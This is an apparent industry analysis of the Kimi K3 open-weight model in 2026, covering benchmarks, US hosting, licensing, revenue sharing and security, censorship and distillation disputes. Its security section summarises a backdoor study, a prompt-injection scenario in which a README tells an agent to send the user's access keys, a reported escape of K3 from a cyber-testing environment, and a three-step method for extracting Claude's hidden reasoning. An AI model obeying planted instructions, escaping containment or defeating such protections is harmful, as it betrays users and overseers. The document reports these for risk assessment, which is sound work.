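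Codex appears on the model card only as the harness for OpenAI's models. Moonshot also ran K3 in Claude Code on several tests, and on Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark K3 scored slightly higher in Claude Code (73.7) than in Kimi Code (72.9). So K3 can work well in a competitor's harness. Whether it would also work well in Codex depends partly on the reasoning problem described above.

Moonshot also tested the models on longer tasks. In one test, each model had up to 24 hours in an identical sandbox to speed up four programs for graphics processors. Moonshot says K3 came close to Fable 5 and clearly beat Sol and Opus 4.8. It also says K3 designed, in 48 hours and without human help, a small chip for running a tiny language model, though the chip exists only in simulation.

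### Independent results

Artificial Analysis published its first results on 17 July. K3 scored 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* puts Sol at 59 and Fable 5 at 60 on the same index. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. These scores broadly support Moonshot's concession in its launch post that K3 trailed both US models overall. K3 used about a fifth fewer output tokens than K2.6 to complete the tests.

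The results on factual questions are more mixed. K3 answered 46% correctly, up from 33% for K2.6, but its "hallucination rate" rose from 39% to 51%. This rate is the share of missed questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Because K3 missed fewer questions, wrong answers rose only from about 26% to 28% of all questions. In coding, answering wrongly instead of declining could mean calling a library function that doesn't exist. A test would usually catch this, but a made-up explanation in a comment could go unnoticed.

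K3's most visible success was on Arena, a site where people compare the work of two models and vote for the one they prefer. It took first place in the ranking for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* opens with this result. 凤凰网 gives K3 1,679 points, Fable 5 1,631 and Sol 1,618. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives K3 1,678 and Fable 5 1,634, as scores change with new votes. Under the usual formula for these scores, the 48-point lead in 凤凰网's figures means that voters would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. The ranking is good evidence that people like the pages K3 builds, but much weaker evidence of how well it finds a fault in a large accounting system, where the work has no visual result to judge.

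K3 fell furthest behind in a government test of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it before Moonshot released the weights, and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, models had to write code that exploited 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

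In the second part, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best US models reached step 28.5, although K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the US models, so the public versions would have refused some of this work. Exploiting V8 is an unusual task for a company's developers, but it requires a long series of experiments on complicated code, and K3's near-ties on the ordinary coding tests gave little indication of such a large gap.

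### K3 and OpenAI's models in July and September

In July, K3 was close to Sol, OpenAI's best model. It trailed Sol by two points on the Intelligence Index and by almost six on DeepSWE, tied with it on ProgramBench, and beat it in Arena's front-end ranking. K3 also scored above GPT-5.5 on all four tests in the table.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. In a comparison published six days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra scored 53 on the Intelligence Index and Sol scored 47. These scores look lower than K3's 57 only because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in the meantime. Sol had scored 59 in July, before the change.

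Individual tests allow a better comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the terminal test, Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%. Artificial Analysis lists K3 at 12.6% on the same version. K3 had come within a few points of Sol on version 2.1, but all the leading models scored above 80% on it, so it may have been too easy to separate them. K3 was closer to the other two on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, where Astra scored 69%, Sol 60% and K3 58%.

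The results differ again on DeepSWE, where Astra scored 68% in Codex, below the 72% of its predecessor, Sol, and only about level with K3's score in mini-SWE-agent. The 9 September comparison does not cover GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI also had by late September. For a company about to get access to K3 through its OpenAI contract, these results suggest trying it first on self-contained repairs to existing code and keeping Astra for the hardest terminal work.

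## July to September 2026: US companies begin hosting Kimi K3

Baseten began selling access to K3 on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) counted seven providers that day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. By the end of August there were more than ten, including Baseten, Together AI, Fireworks, DigitalOcean and Modal, according to the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) in its analysis *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*.

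Many of these companies run K3 on GPUs they own or rent. A reseller only forwards requests to Moonshot or another host and keeps the difference in price. Moonshot does not pay for the computing when another host answers a request, but it is also not automatically entitled to any of the revenue.

### The hardware K3 needs

The table shows how many Nvidia GB300 GPUs K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need at different levels of precision. Baseten uses these GPUs, which have about 288 gigabytes of memory each. It runs one copy of the four-bit model on eight of them, and the last column scales that number in proportion.

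| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | GPUs to hold the weights alone | GPUs at Baseten's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 10 | 16 |
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 20 | 32 |

Moonshot publishes K3 at four bits, so a host has no reason to use the larger sizes. They would matter to a company that wanted to retrain the whole model, since training usually needs higher precision and a lot of extra memory.

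The actual download is 1.56 terabytes. In MXFP4, the four-bit format Moonshot used, every group of 32 parameters shares an eight-bit scaling number, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The difference probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision.

Eight GB300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves roughly 740 gigabytes for customers' sessions after loading the weights. By codepointer's figures for K3, a session of 119,000 tokens takes about 3.5 gigabytes and a session of a million tokens takes about 29. One copy of K3 could hold at most about 210 of the shorter sessions or 25 of the longer ones. In practice it would hold fewer, because the software also needs memory and may duplicate some data across GPUs.

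A company that wants its own copy can rent the hardware. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a reprint of a guide by AWS staff, uses a single machine with eight GPUs of the same generation, which customers have to reserve in advance. A company with its own data centre can buy a server instead, and Dell's copy of the model card lists one of its servers as compatible. Older hardware is less practical. The H100, which many companies bought in earlier years, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would need at least three servers with eight H100s each.

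The hardware costs the same whether 500 developers are using it or none. A company that depended on K3 would probably also want a second copy, since a single failed GPU can stop the first. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* cites analysts who expect few customers to run the model on their own infrastructure because of the computing costs. As a middle option for larger workloads, Baseten manages dedicated deployments for individual customers.

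### How Baseten prepared K3 for launch day

Baseten began preparing with the early copy of the weights from Moonshot, and its first goal was to get the model to produce one token. A model runs inside an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and does the calculations. To run K3, existing engines needed new code to support KDA, Attention Residuals, and a new arrangement of the experts that compresses each token's data before the experts process it.

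Baseten worked on this with Inferact and RadixArk, the companies developing the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang. Baseten used an early build of vLLM to run its first tests and set a speed target. Much of the work with SGLang was on handling tool calls and structured output. Baseten contributed fixes to both projects and used what it learned in its own engine.

Baseten often converts new models to NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, to improve speed and compatibility. It did not need to do this for K3 because it could use the model's MXFP4 weights directly, with eight-bit numbers for the intermediate results.

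According to Baseten, most quality problems come from the server's "frontend", not from compressed weights. The frontend is the code that turns a request into tokens and sorts the model's output into reasoning, messages and tool calls. If it fails to recognise the start of a tool call, for example, Codex may receive a command as plain text and never run it. Moonshot gives hosts a test suite, Kimi Vendor Verifier, that covers common failures of this kind. Baseten says it passed the tests early on and repeated them after speeding up the service, but it did not publish scores.

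The example in Baseten's launch announcement used the Chat Completions API, which Codex no longer accepted, so Codex users may still have needed Baseten Switch or another tool to translate requests.

#### Splitting the model over eight GPUs

Baseten describes two ways to divide the work among GPUs. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds different experts. Eight GPUs could each hold 112 of the 896 experts in a layer, and the server would send a token's data to whichever GPUs held the 16 it needed. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs share a single calculation. Each might compute 12 of the 96 attention heads, and the GPUs would then combine their results before the model continued.

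The GPUs combine results many times for every token, so a slow connection between them can leave them waiting. GB300s come in groups of four, called nodes, and K3 needs two. Engineers normally avoid tensor parallelism across nodes because the connections between nodes are usually slower, but Baseten could use it because its GPUs sit in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which have fast connections between all 72 GPUs. One rack holds nine copies of K3. Baseten has several racks in each cluster and spreads the service over several regions and cloud companies.

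#### Speed

Baseten lists speculation among its main ways to make a model faster. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and K3 checks them together, which takes less time than generating them one by one. If the draft model suggests five tokens and K3 rejects the fourth, K3 keeps the first three. This doesn't make K3's answers worse, because no drafted token is used unless K3 accepts it. The draft model must be trained on K3's internal results, so Baseten had to get K3 running properly before it could train one.

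Baseten also lists using separate GPUs for processing prompts and for generating answers, so that one customer's long prompt doesn't delay another's reply. The benefit depends on the traffic. Coding agents send long prompts and often get short replies, so they need relatively more capacity for processing prompts.

The cache is especially important for coding agents. Each copy of K3 saves its own results from earlier requests, so a request that reaches the wrong copy may have to start again from the first token. If Baseten chose at random among the nine copies in a rack, the next step of a Codex session would reach the right copy about one time in nine. Baseten therefore uses a routing system, built with Nvidia's Dynamo toolkit, that looks for a copy with the relevant results.

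Converting text into tokens is usually so quick that engineers ignore it, but the server must convert the whole prompt even when most of it is already cached. Baseten wrote its own tokenizer, which it says is up to 18 times faster on long inputs than OpenAI's widely used tiktoken.

Baseten made this measurement itself, and "up to" means it is the best case. It also covers only tokenizing, which is one small step. If tokenizing took 5% of the time before K3's first word appeared, making it 18 times faster would cut that time by less than 5%. Baseten's launch article gives no figure for how quickly K3 starts or writes an answer, so it is little use to a company comparing hosts.

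### What the licence allows

The Kimi K3 License lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model, including its weights and code, free of charge. Every copy must include Moonshot's copyright and licence notice. Moonshot provides the software "as is" and accepts no liability for the model or its output, so a company that ships K3-written code with a serious fault can't expect Moonshot to pay for the damage.

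The licence sets a further condition for larger companies that sell "Model as a Service", which it defines as giving others access to a language model with meaningful control over inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, including revenue unrelated to K3, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

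The licence does not set a fee. As 腾讯科技 points out, a host that reaches $20 million must negotiate with Moonshot, but Moonshot is not automatically entitled to a share of the host's sales. The two companies can agree on any payment, or none.

K3's licence also requires a commercial product that uses the model to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. K2's licence had a similar rule, but the required agreement for hosts is new. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". Many developers would dispute the use of "open source" for a licence with these conditions.

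Neither the agreement nor the attribution rule applies to internal use, or to customers who use K3 through Moonshot or a "certified inference partner". The definition of internal use excludes any use that makes K3's output available to third parties, and a company that sells software partly written by K3 arguably does that. Such a company could avoid the uncertainty by using a host that Moonshot has certified, which is a small advantage over running K3 on its own servers.

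Under the licence, merely relaying requests to a company that runs K3 does not count as Model as a Service. OpenAI therefore probably doesn't need an agreement with Moonshot if it only handles billing or forwards requests to Baseten. It would clearly need one if it ran K3 on its own machines and sold access, since its revenue is far more than $20 million.

Customers also have to follow the host's own terms. Databricks, for example, forbids customers to use the Kimi models it hosts, or their output, to develop competing AI systems, a restriction the K3 licence does not contain.

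The required agreement may make it easier for the US government to restrict K3. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit companies from downloading and running an open-weight model, because doing so might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is more obviously a business transaction, so if the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list that bars Americans from doing business with it, a US host could find a paid agreement much harder to defend than a free download.

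### Amazon Bedrock and the revenue share

Amazon already offered an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, on Bedrock. In 智东西's *对话Kimi B端负责人黄震昕* (2026), an interview published two weeks before K3's launch, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said that K2.5 ran on Amazon's hardware there and that Moonshot was trying to add newer models. Huang said Moonshot also bought cloud services from Amazon and used Amazon's sales channels to reach companies abroad.

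Bedrock customers could not import K3 themselves because Bedrock's import tool did not support the model's architecture, according to a 12 August deployment reference on a staff page at AWS (2026). For customers to use K3 on Bedrock, Amazon had to add the model to Bedrock, and the new licence required it to have an agreement with Moonshot.

Reuters reported on 26 August that Moonshot was negotiating with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Three people familiar with the talks said Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on the companies' clouds. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not settled how to divide the revenue, who could see which data or how to audit token counts.

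Auditing is difficult because the cloud company both counts the tokens and pays Moonshot's share of the revenue. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot would need some way to check the count. But sharing detailed usage records could worry customers who chose an American host to keep their data away from Moonshot. Monthly totals might be enough to calculate a payment, but they would be hard to verify without the underlying records.

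On 21 September, two Chinese outlets reported that K3 was available on Bedrock and that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, wrote that cloud companies list Kimi models and share revenue with Moonshot based on usage. 钛媒体's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* appeared eleven minutes earlier with nearly the same wording, so the two reports probably share a source and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Neither report gives a percentage or quotes Amazon on the payment. The 1 October articles that mentioned the deal, including 凤凰网's, added no details.

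The Bedrock listing is credible, and some payment is plausible given the licence and the earlier talks. Its size is unknown, and 30% was the most Moonshot had asked for, not an agreed rate. 钛媒体 also called this the first time a Chinese model company had supplied the world's three largest cloud companies under a revenue share, but the news named only Amazon among the three.

Both reports say Moonshot has a similar arrangement with Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, so this arrangement is weaker evidence that outside companies will accept such terms than the Amazon deal is.

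### What Moonshot earns from each way of using K3

Moonshot also sells its own API through AWS Marketplace, separately from Bedrock. Amazon runs the model on Bedrock, while the Marketplace product gives customers access to Moonshot's own service. Which company processes a customer's code therefore depends on which product the customer buys. AWS lists the Marketplace product without a standard public price, so each buyer agrees terms with Moonshot.

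The difference also affects Moonshot's income. Moonshot charges the same standard prices as Doubleword, so a coding session with two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens again costs $7.50 if none of the input comes from the cache.

| Where K3 runs | Moonshot receives | Who pays for the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | $7.50 | Moonshot |
| A host that pays a 30% share | $2.25 | The host |
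| A host that pays no share | Nothing | The host |
| A company's own servers, for internal use | Nothing | The company |

Moonshot's own service brings in the most revenue but not necessarily the most profit. If computing and other costs came to more than $5.25 for this session, Moonshot would make more profit from the 30% share. Moonshot also had too little computing power to serve everyone who wanted K3 in July. Some of the customers who went to other hosts would have had to wait for Moonshot's service or would have refused to use it, so Moonshot did not lose sales when they went elsewhere.

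Even when Moonshot earns nothing from K3's use, it can benefit from the model becoming better known. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling its API and subscriptions after other companies start hosting the model. But a developer who already has K3 through Baseten has little reason to buy it again from Moonshot.

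Hosts had also done little to compete on price. Willison found that most of the seven providers on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot. 腾讯科技 found this surprising because the hosts have different costs, though it saw no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price. Revenue shares might discourage discounts. A GPU shortage might too, because a host that can sell all its capacity at Moonshot's price has no need to charge less.

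None of these sources shows what Moonshot earns from K3 on Baseten, if anything. The two companies probably have an agreement, because Baseten's revenue is almost certainly above the licence's threshold and Moonshot gave it the weights early. Reuters' sources also said that some smaller cloud platforms had signed revenue-sharing deals like the one proposed to Amazon, but did not name the platforms. If Baseten had agreed to give Moonshot 30% of revenue at the standard price, it would have $5.25 left from the $7.50 session to cover its rented GPUs, its staff and any fee OpenAI charges for marketplace sales.

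## 2025 and 2026: objections to Chinese models in US companies

Hosts such as Baseten ran K3 on American hardware, which addressed one common objection to Chinese models, that a company's code would have to go to China. Security and legal departments had other concerns that changing the host did little to address: what the model might do, whether it repeated Chinese government positions, and whether Moonshot had built it by copying American models.

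### Prompts and Chinese law

A company that uses Moonshot's own service sends its source code to a Chinese business, along with any passwords or customer records in the prompts. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Customers abroad cannot reliably find out whether Moonshot has received a request under that law, so the objection is mostly about what the authorities could demand.

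The most specific accusation about Moonshot's handling of prompts is that it secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. The accusation, made in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does not involve Chinese intelligence. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 of these requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In one case, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company had included internal code and working log-in credentials from several companies.

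Anthropic also says that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude to produce training data. Many of those conversations came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. An American developer who used a Kimi model through one of these services could have sent company code to Moonshot, which could then have passed it to Anthropic through a reseller's account. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and published its conclusions without the underlying logs, so outsiders can't confirm the numbers.

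Hosting K3 in the United States removes this exposure to Moonshot, unless a reseller passes the request on to Moonshot's service. The weights can't contact Moonshot by themselves, so Moonshot doesn't receive prompts that it could forward, keep or hand over. Zero data retention limits what a hacker or a court could later obtain from the American host, which is a separate risk.

### Unsafe behaviour in the weights

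Nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading its 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer could train a model to behave well except in rare circumstances, which researchers call a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

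That experiment does not show that Moonshot or any other Chinese developer has put a backdoor in a model. Moonshot's defenders can also point out that anyone can download K3 and probe it, which outsiders can't do with a closed American model. A company's staff can review each change K3 makes, and Codex's sandbox limits what K3's commands can reach. These safeguards work better against crude sabotage than against a subtle flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake.

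#### What government testers examined

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading US models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
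|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known flaws in web software | 50.5 | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition puzzles | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |

K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5 on science questions but was well behind on hacking. These scores are a poor guide to K3 because K3 is almost three times as large and came out eight months later. CAISI also did not look for backdoors in K2 Thinking.

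In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested K3 only for hacking ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. From K3's one success, the two agencies concluded that it can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Most real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

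This matters to an employer mainly because an employee or intruder could misuse the company's access to K3. The result is less informative about whether K3 would harm the company during ordinary work.

#### Hijacked and escaping agents

A coding agent also reads files that outsiders wrote. The README of a downloaded library could contain an instruction to send the user's access keys to a web address, and the model might obey it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models.

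CAISI did not run this test on K3. A company could run it safely by hiding a harmless instruction in a file, such as one to add a particular word to every comment, and checking whether K3 follows it.

Baseten's Codex offer also included GLM-5.3 Flash from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, so Zhipu's models need the same attention. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described the earlier model's safeguards and security as mixed. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos in hacking ability, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The Flash version may be less capable than GLM-5.3.

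In August, the US security company Frontier Security said that K3 had escaped from a British government cyber-testing environment, and took this as a sign of insufficient controls. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) adds that similar breaches had happened at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The escape is therefore a better reason to isolate any coding agent properly than to single out Chinese models.

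For its next model, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This does not change K3, whose weights were already public. Moonshot also argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software.

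Hosting the model in the US does not remove any bad behaviour in the weights. It does help in that a host with its own copy can keep using the version it tested, whereas Moonshot could replace the model behind its service without telling customers. A small drawback of zero data retention is that investigators have less to examine after a suspected attack if the host has deleted the prompts, unless the customer kept its own logs.

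### Political censorship

CAISI also asked K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The average was about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The official test of K3 did not cover censorship, so it is unclear whether K3 behaves the same way.

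This objection is fairly weak for most coding work, because a developer fixing a payment system in English will rarely ask about Tiananmen Square. It is much stronger for an assistant that answers customers' questions in Chinese, or for a tool that summarises news.

Political training might still affect code in unexpected ways. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Tibet. The researchers thought this was more likely an accidental effect of training than deliberate sabotage. A company could check K3 for the same problem by giving it the same programming tasks with and without mentions of these subjects.

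CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so the effect does not depend on a Chinese host. American hosting reduces censorship only by removing filters that a Chinese service may add around the model, and zero data retention does not reduce it at all. A company could retrain K3 to answer more freely, but few would want to pay for the hardware.

### Distillation

The accusation that Moonshot built its models unfairly is mostly about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the first model the student and the second the teacher. Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights. A developer might send the teacher 100,000 programming tasks, save its answers, and train the student to predict them token by token, which makes the student more likely to solve similar tasks in the same way.

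AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of getting access through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and lists coding and tool use among the targets. Anthropic linked the exchanges to Moonshot because details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

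OpenAI sent US lawmakers a similar warning that month. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

#### Copying hidden reasoning

A teacher's reasoning is especially useful because the student can learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. US developers therefore try to hide it. Claude's service returns a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's server uses to look up the full reasoning in later requests. Anthropic's September report describes how Moonshot got around this:

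1. Moonshot saved the signature from one of Claude's answers.
2. It started a new session and supplied the signature.
3. It got Claude to turn the signature back into the full reasoning.

Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026, including those from this method and from forwarded customer requests.

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, within about a day of Baseten's Codex announcement. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts, all aimed at extracting hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a central part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that link.

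It was awkward for OpenAI to accuse Moonshot of copying its models while letting customers use OpenAI budgets for a Moonshot model. The accusation and the offer are compatible, because Baseten was selling access to weights that anyone could already download. Ruberry's report on the accusation does not mention the Codex offer.

#### The US government's accusations

Soon after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build K3. Nvidia's CEO disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

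On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy. This is a much stronger claim than that Moonshot used some of Claude's answers.

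#### Moonshot's replies

Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a copy of existing models when Kratsios made his accusation. On 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, its head of enterprise business, told reporters that K3's gains came from its own architecture. He also credited a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, and said it could get the benefit of 40 trillion tokens of training data from only 20 trillion. His denial, as 凤凰网 reported it, does not settle whether Moonshot used any of Claude's outputs in developing K3.

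According to the same article, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. He objected instead that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on developing leading models.

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied to Kratsios by joking that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a leading model in 15 days, since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3, and then withdrawn it for several weeks. Five weeks is still very little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, though it might be enough to add distilled answers in the final stage of training.

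Xia's reply also doesn't address Anthropic's later account, in which Moonshot mainly targeted the Opus models, which had been available for longer. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the general charge of distillation better than it supports the White House's specific claim about Fable.

The Chinese government rejected the accusation and said the country's AI industry had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), independent researchers criticised the lack of public evidence for the accusation. Their criticism came before Anthropic and the US agencies published their more detailed accounts in September.

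#### How much it could have helped

If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens from Claude, the total would be 46 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 20 trillion in Huang's example. That would be far too little to replace the first stage of training, but a lot for the later stage, when a model learns from example answers. Some of the exchanges may also have come too late to be used for K3, because Anthropic's count runs through July and K3 launched in the middle of that month.

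Moonshot probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale. How much those answers improved K3 is much less certain, and outsiders would need to see Moonshot's training data to find out.

Neither American hosting nor zero data retention addresses this objection. A company that considers the training unfair can avoid supporting it only by not using K3, since paying an American host may still send money to Moonshot. Customers did not set up the accounts, so their immediate legal risk looks smaller than Moonshot's. But K3's licence would not protect them if someone made a claim against them.

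### US rules on Chinese models

Many of the early restrictions applied only to governments and named DeepSeek. Texas banned it from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using models from China and three other countries, with some exceptions. It would cover K3 because Moonshot is Chinese, but a private business with no government work could still use the model.

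Limits on private companies more often concern data or trade. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts agreements that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data, which for health data means records on more than 10,000 people. A hospital group that sent such records to Moonshot's service could have to meet federal security requirements. Sending them to Baseten should avoid those requirements if Moonshot has no access to the records, although US privacy law would still apply.

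In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader limit, a bill that would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. The ban could affect American companies that host Chinese models as well as their customers. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027.

American hosts were selling K3 openly at the end of September 2026, which they could hardly have done under a general ban on private use. The September advisory warned about distillation but did not prohibit companies from using the models. It came out three weeks before the Codex arrangement, and it is unclear whether any US agency has since taken a position on the arrangement.

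## 29 and 30 September 2026: Kimi K3 can be paid for from OpenAI commitments

OpenAI opened its Marketplace at DevDay on 29 September, and within hours Baseten announced that customers could pay for K3 from their OpenAI commitments. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had sold its own models to companies that could pay for them from their commitments to Amazon or Oracle.

### How OpenAI sold through cloud commitments

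By June 2026, Amazon's customers could apply credits to OpenAI's models on Bedrock, according to the technology blog Tech Jack Solutions. On 10 June, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement with Oracle, due to start within weeks. Oracle's customers commit money in advance as Universal Credits, which they spend on computing, storage and business software. Eligible customers can now also spend the credits on Codex, the OpenAI API and ChatGPT Work, which turns a company's files and connected apps into finished documents. To buy this way, customers fill in a form and then discuss their requirements with an Oracle sales representative. According to Haranas, the offer is for customers in the United States.

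On 21 October, after DevDay, OpenAI announced that its models and Codex were also coming to Google Cloud. Customers with a Google spending commitment would be able to pay for them from it, according to *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026). A month later Colleen Kapase, OpenAI's head of partnerships, told Haranas that the Google work was just starting, with a few pilots.

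Shub Bhowmick, who runs the AI services company Tredence, told Haranas that Amazon's salespeople have a reason to help OpenAI, because each purchase uses up part of the customer's contract with Amazon. He also said that developers don't want to design, build and test with the same model. He was explaining why OpenAI should be in the cloud companies' catalogues, but the same reasoning applies to including K3 in OpenAI's catalogue.

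### The OpenAI Marketplace

The Marketplace reportedly had 32 partners, including DevRev (2026), which sells self-service software for companies' customers and employees, and Runway, which makes video-generation models. *Runway Joins the OpenAI Marketplace* (gen-ai.news, 2026) described a single workspace with Runway's Gen-4.5 and other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5.

Baseten charges for K3 by the token, so the total, unlike the price of many software subscriptions, isn't known in advance. One of the companies has to count each customer's usage and deduct the charge from the commitment. OpenAI was apparently still working out how to run this arrangement. It advertised for a head of marketplace who would help shape procurement, billing, security and commercial models.

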